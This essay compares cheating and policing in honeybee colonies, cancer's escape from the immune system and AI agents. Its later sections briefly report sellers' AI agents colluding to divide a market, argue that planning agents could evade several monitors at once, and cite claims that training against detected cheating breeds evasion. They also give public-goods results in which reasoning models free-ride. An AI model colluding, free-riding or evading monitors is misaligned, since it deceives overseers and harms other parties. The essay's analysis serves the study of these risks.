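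*Killing and Replacing Queen-Laid Eggs* (Kärcher and Ratnieks, 2014) reports that workers in experiments that moved eggs killed about 98% of worker-laid eggs but also about 50% of the queen's, which would be a very high rate of false sanctions. When Kärcher and Ratnieks left the queen's eggs where she laid them, workers wrongly removed only 9.6% of those in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers over two days. The queen soon laid again in most of the emptied cells, so only about 1.5% of cells lost an egg and had no replacement within three days.

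The 98% figure may also be too high. Pirk (2001), in *Reproductive conflicts in honeybee colonies*, found signs that workers recognise which colony an egg comes from, and concluded that transfer experiments overestimate egg removal.

Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured egg-laying by workers in ordinary colonies. Visscher chose queens with a rare form of an enzyme, so that eggs with a different form had to come from workers. Workers laid an estimated 7% of the male eggs, though the data were consistent with 4% to 14%. About one worker in 10,000 was laying, or three or four bees in a colony of 35,000. If workers lay 7% of male eggs but produce 0.1% of adult males, roughly one in 70 of their eggs survives.

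Other workers removed worker-laid eggs fast enough to halve the number remaining every 27 minutes. The rate must have slowed, because otherwise almost no eggs would have survived the three days to hatching. It may have slowed because some worker-laid eggs resemble the queen's more closely than others, or because workers are less selective about older eggs. Once an egg hatches, the larva is safe because workers don't distinguish it from the queen's larvae.

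### The relatedness explanation

One explanation for why workers destroy other workers' eggs is kin selection, the theory that a behaviour can spread because it helps relatives who carry the same genes. Relatedness here is the expected share of a worker's genes that a relative also carries by descent.

A male bee has no father and gets a single set of genes from his mother. A worker's son therefore carries half of her genes, a relatedness of 0.5. Half of the worker's genes came from the queen, and the queen's son, who is the worker's brother, has an even chance of carrying each of those, so his relatedness to the worker is 0.25.

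The sons of other workers are nephews, and their relatedness depends on how many males the queen mated with. Two workers with different fathers share 0.25 of their genes. Two with the same father share 0.75, because a male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. A worker passes half its genes to its son, so the son of a half-sister has a relatedness of 0.125 and the son of a full sister 0.375. If the queen mated with n males who fathered equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to its nephews is

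1/8 + 1/(4n)

A worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375 if the queen has one mate, 0.25 with two and 0.15 with ten, and it approaches 0.125 as the number of mates grows. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a honeybee worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. It passes on more copies of its genes if the colony raises a brother instead of a nephew, and more still if it raises its own son. Each worker therefore has a reason to lay eggs while stopping other workers from doing so.

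The wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica* fits this explanation well. Some of its queens mate once and others several times, and workers police only in colonies where the queen has mated more than once.

### The efficiency explanation

Policing might also evolve because laying workers make the colony less productive. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) describes several ways this could happen. Workers that compete to lay spend less time gathering food and feeding larvae. The colony may get more male larvae than it can raise, and workers may replace the queen's female eggs with their own male eggs. If these losses are large enough, workers gain from policing even where they are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's.

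Hammond and Keller compared the two explanations across 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. If relatedness were the explanation, workers should produce most of the males in species where nephews are closer relatives than brothers. In 30 of the 43 such species, workers produced less than 10% of the males. Across all 50 species, there was no significant link between relatedness and the share of males that were workers' sons.

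In 2006 Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks reached the opposite conclusion from data on 109 species. Ratnieks reports that, among species whose behaviour was known, workers policed in all 7 where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only 7 of the 34 others. Workers' sons made up 0.14% of males in the first kind of species and 14% in the second. Both analyses allowed for the fact that closely related species tend to be similar.

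Queens may explain part of this disagreement. In species with small colonies, the queen often eats workers' eggs herself or attacks workers that try to lay. Ratnieks lists queen policing in 30 of the 34 species where relatedness gives workers no reason to police. Workers' sons could therefore be rare in many of Hammond and Keller's species even if the workers did no policing. Hammond and Keller doubted that queens were responsible, because a queen can control only a small colony and they found no link between colony size and how common workers' sons were. But they did not measure policing, so the larger study is better evidence about when workers police.

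The Cape honeybee of South Africa offers a cleaner test of whether relatedness or colony efficiency explains policing. Its workers can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, each almost a clone of its mother. On average, a worker is as closely related to another worker's daughters as to the queen's, so relatedness gives it no reason to prefer the queen's eggs. Pirk found that Cape colonies nevertheless removed worker-laid eggs efficiently. Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, got mixed results from three colonies, one of which did not remove worker-laid eggs at all. Colony efficiency can apparently be enough to sustain policing, but policing seems more dependable where relatedness also favours it.

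### Frank's model of mutual policing

In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank published a general model of groups whose members police one another. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, set out its simplest version. Each member has a level of competitiveness, z, and a level of policing, a. The group averages are Z and A, and c is the cost of policing. A member's fitness is

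w = [A − ca + (z/Z)(1 − A)] × [1 − Z(1 − A)]

The first bracket is the member's share of what the group produces. Policing divides a fraction A of the resources equally, and members get the rest in proportion to how competitive they are. The policing a member does reduces its own share. The second bracket is the group's productivity, which falls as competition rises and recovers as policing suppresses competition.

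Without policing, selection favours a competitiveness of z = 1 − r, where r is relatedness within the group. Clones (r = 1) therefore don't compete, and as relatedness falls, group members compete harder and produce less.

Now suppose that a few members start to police slightly. For each small unit of policing, a member gives up c(1 − z), because the cost comes out of a group whose productivity is 1 − z. Policing also raises the group's productivity by z for each unit, and relatives of the police benefit in proportion to r. Policing spreads if rz > c(1 − z). Substituting z = 1 − r gives

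c < 1 − r

| Relatedness, r | Competitiveness without policing | Productivity without policing | Policing spreads if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Low relatedness can favour policing because competition is fiercer where relatedness is low, so policing has more waste to prevent and the members who do it have less to lose. Brandvain and Wade show that high relatedness favours policing if competition stays the same. With z fixed at 0.5, the condition is c < r. This is because the benefits of policing go to the group, and closer relatives have more interest in one another's success. The argument for low relatedness fails at r = 0, where members compete away everything the group could produce and selection neither favours nor opposes the first police.

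Brandvain and Wade also found that members who police and members who don't can coexist for a very long time. A population may take longer to reach the outcome Frank predicted than most species survive.

Policing in this model also weakens self-restraint. When r is 0.5, c is 0.1 and policing suppresses half of all competition, selection favours a competitiveness of 0.69, up from 0.5 without policing. Productivity still improves, because only about 0.34 gets past the policing. But if policing suddenly stopped, productivity would fall to 0.31, compared with 0.5 in a group that had never policed.

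### Do fewer workers try to lay?

Policing seems to deter insect workers from reproducing. In *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared the honeybee with several species of wasp and found that fewer workers reproduce in species where policing destroys more of the eggs workers lay. The science writer Milius adds that in species with closer family ties, workers were more likely to lay eggs while the queen was alive. If kinship were the main source of restraint, they should have been less likely to lay.

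The difference probably comes from what a cheat loses by cheating. In Frank's model, a member loses nothing extra by competing, so it has no reason to stop even when policing blocks most of the gain. An insect worker that lays eggs has less time and energy for raising the queen's offspring, to which it is also related. Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, argue that effective policing can therefore remove any incentive to lay.

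A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that a fraction s of a honeybee worker's eggs survive, and that for each egg it lays the colony raises b fewer of the queen's sons. The worker gains 0.5s through its own sons and loses 0.25b through its brothers, so laying pays only if

b < 2s

If every egg survived, a worker would benefit from laying unless each egg made the colony lose at least two of the queen's sons. If 2% survive, she benefits only if the colony loses fewer than one of those sons for every 25 eggs she lays. Policing can thus deter laying even though nobody punishes the worker that lays.

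The comparison covers only about ten species, and they differ in more than policing. Relatedness can also affect how many workers lay eggs by changing how much they police each other, so it is hard to separate the effects of relatedness and policing completely.

### Honeybees that lay queen-like eggs

The more reliably workers destroy the eggs they recognise as worker-laid, the more a worker gains by laying eggs they can't recognise. If policing killed half of all worker-laid eggs, a perfect disguise could at most double the number that survived. If policing killed 98%, it could increase the number up to fiftyfold.

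In a few rare honeybee lineages, known as anarchistic, workers evade policing. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* (Oi, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how these workers activate their ovaries while the queen is present and lay eggs with high levels of chemicals typical of the queen's eggs. The chemicals come from the Dufour's gland, near the sting. This disguise presumably explains why so many of the workers' eggs survive. It isn't certain that these chemicals are what fools the other workers, though, because later research suggests that honeybees recognise the queen's eggs by some other, unknown substance.

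One likely reason anarchistic bees stay rare is that their colonies raise fewer workers and do worse than others, as the efficiency explanation predicts. Anarchistic workers also produce only sons, which don't work and must mate before they can pass on the trait. Cape honeybee workers aren't limited to producing sons.

### The Cape honeybee

In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape honeybees from the south of South Africa to the north, where a different subspecies, *Apis mellifera scutellata*, lives. Cape workers entered its colonies and laid eggs. Cape workers can produce daughters without mating, and those daughters can do the same, so a single worker can found a lineage that spreads from colony to colony. All the parasitic Cape workers in the north descend from one such worker, much as the cells of a tumour descend from one cell that escaped the body's controls.

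*Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002) examined how the parasites reproduce in a colony that has a queen. Her presence normally keeps workers' ovaries inactive, but the parasites activated theirs and laid eggs that were not killed as worker-laid eggs usually are. Active ovaries alone would have been of little use, because a worker that lays recognisable eggs loses almost all of them.

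The parasites may also benefit from gaps in policing. Pirk found that workers in host colonies stopped removing eggs in parts of the hive far from the queen. *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)* (Neumann and Hepburn, 2002) cites evidence that parasites lay where removal is weaker. The parasites seem to combine disguise with acting where enforcers don't look.

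Cape workers have other advantages over ordinary honeybee workers. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* (Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues, 2016) reports that Cape workers' ovaries contain 10 to 20 egg-producing tubes instead of 1 to 5, and that egg-laying parasites live for three to five months instead of six weeks. Host workers also feed parasitic larvae more than their own.

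As parasites multiply, the colony gathers less food, fighting breaks out and the queen disappears. The colony dies after about nine weeks on average. The parasites do little of the work that keeps a colony alive, so they have to find another host.

Estimates of the damage vary. Neumann and Hepburn estimate that 30,000 colonies were taken over. Mumoki, Pirk and colleagues (2022), in *Anniversary of a beekeeper's discovery of thelytoky in Cape honey bees*, estimate that bee-keepers lost between 50,000 and 100,000 colonies in 1993. They add that South African bee-keepers were later losing about 41% of their colonies a year, and that the parasites caused a significant part of those losses. The lineage has spread over about 275,000 square kilometres.

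A parasite that kills its hosts so quickly would normally run short of new ones, but bee-keepers helped this one spread. They moved hives to pollinate crops, transferred combs between colonies and opened hives for inspection, which let parasites past the guards. Before people moved colonies in large numbers, the zone where the two subspecies meet appeared stable. Bee-keepers who stay in one place still have fewer infested colonies than those who travel. The host's policing had therefore worked well enough against the usual cheats, but failed when bee-keepers brought in a new kind.

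Parasitic workers also lay eggs in Cape colonies, probably because policing there is weak. Jordan, Allsopp and colleagues (2008), in *Cheating honeybee workers produce royal offspring*, traced the parentage of 39 developing queens in seven Cape colonies. Of these, 23 were the offspring of workers, including 15 whose mothers came from other colonies. A Cape worker is no less related to a sister's daughter than to the queen's, but a colony that tolerates sisters' eggs also lets in eggs from other colonies' workers.

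### How host colonies resist

Besides finding eggs, host workers can attack the parasites themselves and throw them out. The guards at the entrance provide little protection. Beekman, Wossler and colleagues found in *Parasitic Cape honey bee workers (Apis mellifera capensis)* that guards treat the parasites no differently from other bees.

In *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, Neumann and Pirk (2019) tested whether hosts get better at this with experience. They put 50 young bees of each of three kinds into four host colonies, followed them for ten days, then repeated this with new bees. The table shows the average share of the introduced bees that disappeared each day.

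| Introduced bees | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic Cape lineage | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Other Cape workers | 16.8% | 31.4% |
| Host subspecies, from an unrelated colony | 13.8% | 21.3% |

Cape workers need about six and a half days to become able to lay eggs, and the hosts rejected most of them before then. Neumann and Pirk suggest that colonies learn to recognise the parasites after a first encounter.

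The colonies also removed harmless bees of their own subspecies faster in the second round, so they may partly have become more hostile to strangers in general. All four colonies went through both rounds, so something else that changed between rounds, such as the weather, could also have contributed. Even if the colonies did learn, rejecting most parasites may not save them. Neumann and Hepburn think very few surviving parasites may be enough to start an infestation.

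### When fertility gives the cheat away

Workers would find it harder to disguise their eggs if doing so also changed something else that other workers notice. Oi and colleagues looked for such a link in the common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*. A wasp queen has much more juvenile hormone than her workers. The hormone controls the waxy chemicals on her body that reveal her fertility, and some of the same chemicals mark her eggs.

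The researchers treated workers from 13 colonies with a synthetic substitute for the hormone and compared them with untreated workers. The treated workers laid about twelve times as many eggs, according to the statistical model. Their eggs were chemically more like the queen's, and other workers destroyed a smaller share of them. For a typical colony, the model's estimates imply that workers destroyed about 11% of the treated workers' eggs within a day, compared with 28% of the untreated workers' eggs.

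On its own, this shows that extra hormone helps a worker cheat. But the hormone's other effects might protect against this cheating. A worker that produces more of it to disguise its eggs would probably also carry the queen's chemicals on its own body, and others could then attack it. In the ant *Aphaenogaster cockerelli*, workers attacked nestmates that had no active ovaries after researchers coated those nestmates with a chemical typical of fertile workers. A wasp that is less likely to lose its eggs might therefore be more likely to be attacked, so that its overall sanction rate falls by less or not at all.

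Nobody knows whether common wasps attack fertile workers in this way. A mutation could also break the link by letting workers mark their eggs like a queen's without changing the chemicals on their bodies. Oi and colleagues don't know why this hasn't happened, given how much such a worker would gain.

A fertility signal that a cheat can't suppress protects the colony only if other workers respond to it by attacking, as the Cape honeybee shows. In Cape workers, ovary development and queen-like chemicals tend to increase together, so a fertile parasite often carries a conspicuous sign of its fertility. But many host workers respond to that sign as they would to a queen, by feeding the parasite and giving way to it.

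## Is cancer's escape from the immune system the same problem?

Nearly all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg, and only eggs and sperm can pass their genes on to the next generation. The other cells work for the body and divide only when it needs more of them. A cancer cell multiplies at the body's expense, which is why many biologists describe it as a cheat.

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) identifies five kinds of cooperation that complex bodies depend on, each with its own form of cheating. One co-author, Michael Hochberg, later modelled cheating in AI training.

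| | What cells normally do | How cancer cells cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Divide only when the body needs new cells | Keep dividing |
| Death | Die when they are damaged or no longer useful | Survive |
| Resources | Share oxygen and nutrients | Draw in blood vessels and take more than their share |
| Labour | Specialise in one job | Lose their specialised form |
| Environment | Maintain the material around them | Break it down and invade |

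Cheating here means breaking a shared rule in a way that gives the cell an advantage. The term doesn't imply that cancer cells have evolved a strategy for exploiting bodies. Aktipis and colleagues found cancer or similar growths in animals, plants, fungi and algae. These growths seem to spread to distant parts of the body almost only in animals, perhaps because rigid walls hold plant cells in place.

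*Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) adds a sixth kind of cooperation, staying together. Staying together also makes policing more important. People can often leave a group that contains cheats, but a liver cell can't move away from a cheating neighbour, so the body has to deal with the cheat where it is.

### How the immune system finds a cheat

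In *Redefining the Immune System as a Social Interface for Cooperative Processes*, Muraille (2013) compares the immune system with worker policing in insects, because both have to tell cheats from cooperators. Honeybee workers do this by inspecting eggs, and the immune system does it by inspecting samples that cells display on their surfaces.

Almost every cell continually cuts up some of the proteins it makes. A molecular pump called TAP moves the fragments to where the cell assembles its display molecules, known in humans as HLA, which then carry the fragments to the surface. Three genes encode the main types of HLA, and a person inherits one copy of each gene from each parent, so a cell can have up to six versions that hold different fragments.

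T cells check the protein fragments that other cells display. Each T cell has a receptor that fits only certain fragments. Before T cells mature, the body destroys most of those that react strongly to its normal proteins. Some of the remaining T cells can recognise fragments of mutated proteins, called neoantigens, and use them to find cancer cells. *MHC Hammer reveals genetic and non-genetic HLA disruption in cancer evolution* explains that a mutation creates a target only if an HLA molecule displays the mutated fragment.

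A T cell must be activated before it can kill. Dendritic cells, another type of immune cell, take up debris from dead cells and display fragments of it to T cells. A T cell that fits one of the fragments multiplies, and its descendants kill cells that display the same fragment. T cells also release interferon gamma, a signal that makes nearby cells display more fragments. Policing therefore expands when T cells find cheats, whereas the inspectors in the earlier example became overloaded because their number was fixed.

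A cancer cell could hide from T cells by displaying no HLA molecules. But on healthy cells these molecules also restrain natural killer cells, which may attack a cell that lacks them, much as a tax authority investigates people who file no return.

In autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks healthy cells, which is a false sanction in the terms used earlier. Muraille argues that any system for detecting cheats carries this risk.

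### Elimination, equilibrium and escape

The immunologist Robert Schreiber and colleagues developed the theory of immunoediting, which divides the interaction between tumours and the immune system into three phases. In the first, elimination, immune cells destroy cancer cells before they form a noticeable tumour. In the second, equilibrium, immune cells limit the number of any cancer cells that survive but don't remove them all. Researchers revealed this phase by removing T cells from apparently healthy mice, some of which then quickly developed tumours.

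The third phase is immune escape, in which tumour cells multiply because the immune system can no longer recognise or kill them. Suppose T cells hold a tumour at one million cells, and one cell stops displaying the target that the T cells recognise. If its descendants double every ten days, they will make up half of the tumour after 200 days. After 300 days there will be about a billion, enough to form a lump roughly a centimetre across.

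Here an evader invades a population of plain cheats. As before, its success depends on how much hiding reduces its reproduction compared with how much killing it avoids. Deterrence plays no part, because a cancer cell doesn't change its behaviour when T cells kill its neighbours. T cells can only remove the cells they find, so the next generation comes from the ones they miss.

### Moving tumours between mice

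If the immune system selects for cells it fails to detect, tumours that grew in its presence should be harder for it to recognise than tumours that grew without it. Vijay Shankaran, Schreiber and colleagues tested this in *IFNgamma and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity* (2001). They injected a cancer-causing chemical into normal mice and into mice without working lymphocytes, the group of immune cells that includes T cells. According to Washington University Outlook's *FOUR KEY FINDINGS*, 19% of the normal mice and 58% of the deficient mice developed tumours.

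The researchers then transplanted tumours from both groups into healthy normal mice, which rejected 8 of the 20 tumours from deficient mice, but the tumours from normal mice kept growing. Policing had therefore prevented many tumours, and those that grew despite it were harder to reject.

Some of the escaped tumours had little of the TAP pump. When the researchers gave aggressive tumours more TAP before transplanting them, normal mice rejected them, but mice without lymphocytes did not. This is good evidence that those tumours had survived because low TAP hid them from lymphocytes.

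In *Cross-presentation of dead cell-associated antigens shapes the neoantigenic landscape of tumor immunity*, Lim, Schulz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar transplant test with cell lines they grew from each tumour and found a smaller difference.

| Experiment | Rejected, from immune-deficient mice | Rejected, from normal mice |
|---|---|---|
| Shankaran and colleagues | 8 of 20 (40%) | None |
| Lim and colleagues | 13 of 19 (68%) | 11 of 26 (42%) |

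The difference in the newer experiment is barely statistically significant, and only in a test for a difference in the expected direction. Together, the two results support selection by the immune system but leave its strength uncertain. Many of the tumours from normal mice in the newer experiment were clearly still recognisable to the immune system. They may have suppressed T cells in their first host, or grown faster than T cells could kill them.

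Lim and colleagues also studied how the immune system finds its targets. Dendritic cells have a receptor that recognises actin, a structural protein that dead cells expose. Mice without this receptor developed tumours after a median of 95 days, compared with 113 days for normal mice. Their tumours had no more predicted targets overall, but they had more in proteins that bind to actin. The immune system thus seems to select hardest against the mutations it detects best, leaving cancer cells with other mutations more likely to escape.

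### Lost targets in human lung tumours

Researchers can't repeat the transplant experiment in people, but they can compare cells from different parts of a tumour to work out the order in which changes occurred. *Allele-Specific HLA Loss and Immune Escape in Lung Cancer Evolution* (McGranahan, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2017) looked for lost display (HLA) genes in the lung tumours of 90 patients. In 36 patients, at least some cancer cells had lost one parent's copy of one or more of these genes. In most of these tumours, only some of the cancer cells had the loss, so it probably happened after the cancer began.

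Cancer cells often have unstable chromosomes and lose genes by accident. McGranahan and colleagues therefore simulated how often accidents alone would remove the HLA genes, given how much genetic material each tumour had lost. Small deletions around these genes were significantly more common than the simulation predicted. In four tumours, separate branches of the cancer's family tree had each lost the same versions of the HLA genes, which would be unlikely if losing them brought no advantage.

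The cancer cells also tended to lose the HLA versions that would have displayed more of their mutations to the immune system. Mutations that arose later in a tumour were more likely to create targets for the lost HLA versions than for the remaining ones. In one tumour, 92% of the 1,220 mutations predicted to create targets matched HLA versions that the cancer cells no longer had.

None of the 36 tumours had lost both parents' copies of an HLA gene. McGranahan and colleagues suggest that a cell needs to keep one copy to avoid natural killer cells. If so, hiding helps a cell only up to a point, because a second enforcer, the natural killer cell, attacks cells that hide too much. But deleting both copies may also remove nearby genes that a cell needs to survive, so natural killer cells may not be the only reason tumours keep one.

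Rosenthal, Larose Cadieux and colleagues (2019), in *Neoantigen directed immune escape in lung cancer evolution*, found further evidence that natural killer cells respond to missing HLA. Versions of the display gene HLA-C fall into two groups, which restrain different natural killer cells. In patients with one version from each group, losing either version should release some of these cells, and tumour regions with such a loss contained more of them. Patients whose two versions belong to the same group may lack this protection, because the remaining copy restrains the same natural killer cells.

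The same study examined 258 regions from 88 lung tumours and found that cancer cells lost targets in several ways. In 43 tumours, some cells had lost pieces of chromosome carrying targets that every cancer cell once had. Other cells kept the mutated gene but switched it off. Where immune cells were plentiful and the HLA genes intact, mutations that created targets were less likely to be active than other mutations. Patients whose tumours showed little capacity for evasion stayed disease-free for longer.

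Mice show a similar pattern. *Single cell analysis reveals distinct immune landscapes in transplant and primary sarcomas* reports that the genes that carried targets were less active in tumours grown in mice with a working immune system, but genes in general showed no such difference.

Lung cancer may be an extreme case, because it tends to carry many mutations, which give the immune system many possible targets. *Regulation of the antigen presentation machinery in cancer* cites an analysis of 83,644 tumour samples in which 17% had lost a copy of an HLA gene, compared with 40% of the lung tumours. *Late-Stage Metastatic Melanoma Emerges through a Diversity of Evolutionary Pathways* found that melanomas did not lose targets significantly more often than other mutations. Some patients' tumours had reduced the activity of their targets, but others showed the opposite pattern.

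Researchers also disagree about whether escape becomes more common as cancer spreads. McGranahan and colleagues compared lung tumours with their offshoots in the brain and found seven patients with HLA loss only in the brain and one with loss only in the lung, a difference that could be due to chance. *Genetic immune escape landscape in primary and metastatic cancer* (Martínez-Jiménez, Priestley and colleagues, 2023) covers 6,319 tumours of many kinds. One in four had a genetic change that helps cells escape the immune system, and the rate was generally similar in original tumours and in those that had spread. Much of the selection for escape may therefore happen early. The other three-quarters may have escaped without a genetic change or had few targets to hide from the immune system.

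### Switching T cells off

Cancer cells can also survive by suppressing T cells. T cells carry a receptor called PD-1, which works as an off switch when it binds to PD-L1, a protein on other cells. This is one of several checkpoint signals that stop T cells from damaging healthy tissue. When T cells attack a tumour, they release interferon gamma, which causes cancer cells to make more PD-L1 and so helps to suppress the attack. The immune system can still detect these cancer cells, but they have disabled the T cells that would enforce cooperation.

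Checkpoint drugs block these signals and have given some patients with advanced cancer long remissions. They also remove a safeguard against false sanctions, and some patients' T cells attack healthy organs during treatment.

Stronger policing also increases the advantage of cells that can withstand it. *A comprehensive review of mechanisms underlying resistance to immune checkpoint inhibitors* (Bertucci, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11% to 71% of patients who at first respond to checkpoint drugs later become resistant, with a median of 39% across studies. For the drug nivolumab, the figure was 39% after five years in melanoma and 65% after four years in lung cancer. Studies define resistance differently, so these numbers are only roughly comparable.

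Genetic changes explain some of this resistance. *Multi-omics biomarkers for predicting resistance, hyperprogression, and immune-related toxicity during PD-1/PD-L1 therapy* describes a study of 82 patients that compared biopsies from before and after treatment. Mutations that disabled one of seven genes appeared in 27.8% of patients who took checkpoint drugs and in none who took other cancer drugs. Two of these genes, JAK1 and JAK2, help cells respond to interferon gamma. Another, B2M, encodes a part that all the main HLA molecules need, so a cell without it can display almost nothing to the T cells that would kill it.

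Losing B2M doesn't always protect a tumour. Bertucci and colleagues note that some colorectal cancers without it still respond to checkpoint drugs, possibly because other immune cells help attack them. But tumours without B2M can grow despite natural killer cells, so neither group of enforcers is completely reliable.

Most patients in the biopsy study had none of these mutations, but their T cells may have been worn out. *Defining Non–small Cell Lung Cancer Tumor Microenvironment Changes* found more signs of interferon activity and T-cell exhaustion in lung tumours that had become resistant after responding. This suggests that T cells can reach a tumour and recognise it but still fail to control it.

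A central question is whether resistant cells exist before treatment or change in response to it. Bertucci and colleagues think resistance probably comes mainly from selection of existing cells, although the balance is uncertain. *Clonal driver neoantigen loss under EGFR TKI and immune selection pressures* describes a patient whose vaccine trained T cells to recognise ten mutations in a lung tumour. Cells without one of the main target mutations were present before vaccination and multiplied during treatment. But the patient was also taking a drug that acts on cells with that mutation, so the vaccine may have contributed little to their growth.

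*Immunosurveillance and Immunoediting of Lung Cancer* describes a clearer case, in which a patient was treated with T cells that recognised a single mutation. Only one of the patient's HLA versions could display that mutation. One tumour resisted the treatment, and its cells had lost that HLA version.

### Defences that do not depend on recognition

The body has other defences against cancer besides T cells. A cell with damaged DNA can kill itself, often with the help of a gene called TP53. Elephants have about 100 times as many cells as people but don't get far more cancer, as they would if each of their cells were as likely as a human cell to start a tumour. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that elephants' many copies of TP53 may be one reason.

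Cell suicide still depends on detecting damage, but the cell checks itself, so a normal-looking surface doesn't protect it. Selection can defeat this defence too, by favouring cells whose self-check no longer works. About half of human cancers have mutations in TP53, a gene that helps trigger cell suicide in response to damage.

A tissue's structure can limit cheating even if no cell detects it. The lining of the intestine contains millions of tiny pits called crypts, each with a few stem cells near the bottom. The stem cells' descendants move up the crypt, and the gut sheds most of them within days. A mutation in one of these short-lived cells usually disappears with it. A mutant stem cell can take over its own crypt but has difficulty spreading to others. Crypts sometimes split in two, so containment isn't perfect, but Aktipis and colleagues argue that this structure could greatly slow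 the evolution of cancer.

Perhaps the most powerful defence is to start each body from a single cell. The cells are then almost identical genetically, and in Frank's model of policing, group members with a relatedness of 1 have no reason to compete. Mutations make cells differ as the body grows, but a cheating skin or lung cell can't pass its mutations on to the body's children. Slime moulds lack this protection, because the amoebae that gather into one body can come from different lineages, and a lineage that cheats can do so again in the next generation.

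None of these defences gives an advantage to cells that hide from T cells. They also reduce the number of cheats that T cells have to find, so the immune system's errors do less harm than they would if it worked alone.

### What carries over from cancer

Cancer shows that policing can favour evaders even if they have no intelligence. Cancer cells vary in how visible they are to T cells, and they pass these differences on when they divide. T cells kill the more visible cells, which leaves the less visible ones to multiply. Heritable differences that affect survival are enough to cause selection in any population.

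Cancer is a less useful guide to agents that can plan, because a cell can't work out how to avoid a threat before it appears. Suppose one cell division in a million produces a cell that lacks a particular target. A tumour of a billion cells would then probably contain at least a thousand such cells. If T cells attacked two unrelated targets, only one division in a trillion would remove both at once, so the tumour would probably contain no cell that had lost both that way. T cells could still recognise a cell that had lost only one target by the other. An agent that understood both monitors could plan to avoid them together.

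Even cells can sometimes evade several checks with very few changes. A cell that loses B2M, for instance, displays neither target. Adding monitors therefore helps most when they don't share a weak point, whether or not the evaders plan.

Cancer cells also rarely copy useful changes from one another. A cell that loses an HLA gene passes the loss only to its descendants, so separate branches of the same lung tumour had to lose it independently. A person who discovers a tax loophole can tell thousands of others the same day, and a software agent can share a method just as quickly.

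An immune system can't repair the cancer cells it finds, but the developer of an AI agent can change the agent to remove its reason to cheat. However, Hochberg argues that training only against detected cheating may make the agent better at evasion.

Most tumours also die with their hosts, which gives bodies a large advantage. Each new tumour has to evolve its own means of escape, while animals inherit defences that protected their ancestors over millions of years. If evaders could move from one group to another and keep their means of escape, the enforcers would lose this advantage.

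### Transmissible cancers

A few cancers pass from one animal to another. Tasmanian devils catch a facial tumour when they bite each other, and dogs catch a genital tumour mainly through mating. The dog tumour has outlived the animal in which it began by thousands of years. In softshell clams, a cancer of the blood-like cells can spread through seawater. Aktipis and colleagues report that this kind of disease affects up to 95% of clams in some populations.

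An animal would normally reject another animal's cells, as it would a transplant, because their display molecules look foreign. The cells of the most common devil tumour display almost none of these molecules. The genes for them are intact but mostly inactive, and interferon gamma can restore the display in the laboratory. It is still unclear why natural killer cells don't stop a tumour that displays so few of these molecules.

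Transmissible tumours depend on a supply of hosts, as the parasitic Cape honeybees do. The dog tumour seldom kills, and some dogs' immune systems eventually destroy it. The devil tumour usually kills within a year or so and has wiped out most of the devils in many parts of Tasmania.

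## Do AI agents cooperate when others can sanction or block them?

An AI agent can be built on a language model, a program that learns to predict text. The agent's software describes the situation to the model, lists possible actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, and carries out the one the model picks. Unlike a tumour cell, such an agent can respond to the threat of a fine, so deterrence could in principle work on it.

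Owners can train or instruct their own agents, or run software that checks what those agents do, but this does little for anyone else. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's agent that deals with a seller's agent. Each may serve its owner perfectly, but neither owner controls the other's agent. Agents that seem harmless alone can also do harm together. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites sellers' agents that divided a market between them without being told to. Shared rules could cover both cases if agents follow them.

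### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't, and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent either gave the recipient one token or took away three. Agents got new labels every round, so none could build a reputation.

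If all seven agents joined the sanctioning group, a member that kept its 20 tokens instead of contributing them would gain about 15.4 tokens. The other six could cancel that gain by each spending one token on punishment, which would take 18 tokens from the free rider.

Traditional models, which answer directly, contributed 69–94% of their tokens. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed 27–63%.

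| Model | Tokens contributed | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | over 99% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 98% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 98% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 63% | 70% | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 46% | 43% | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 46% | 48% | 51% |
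| o1-mini | 27% | 28% | 69% |

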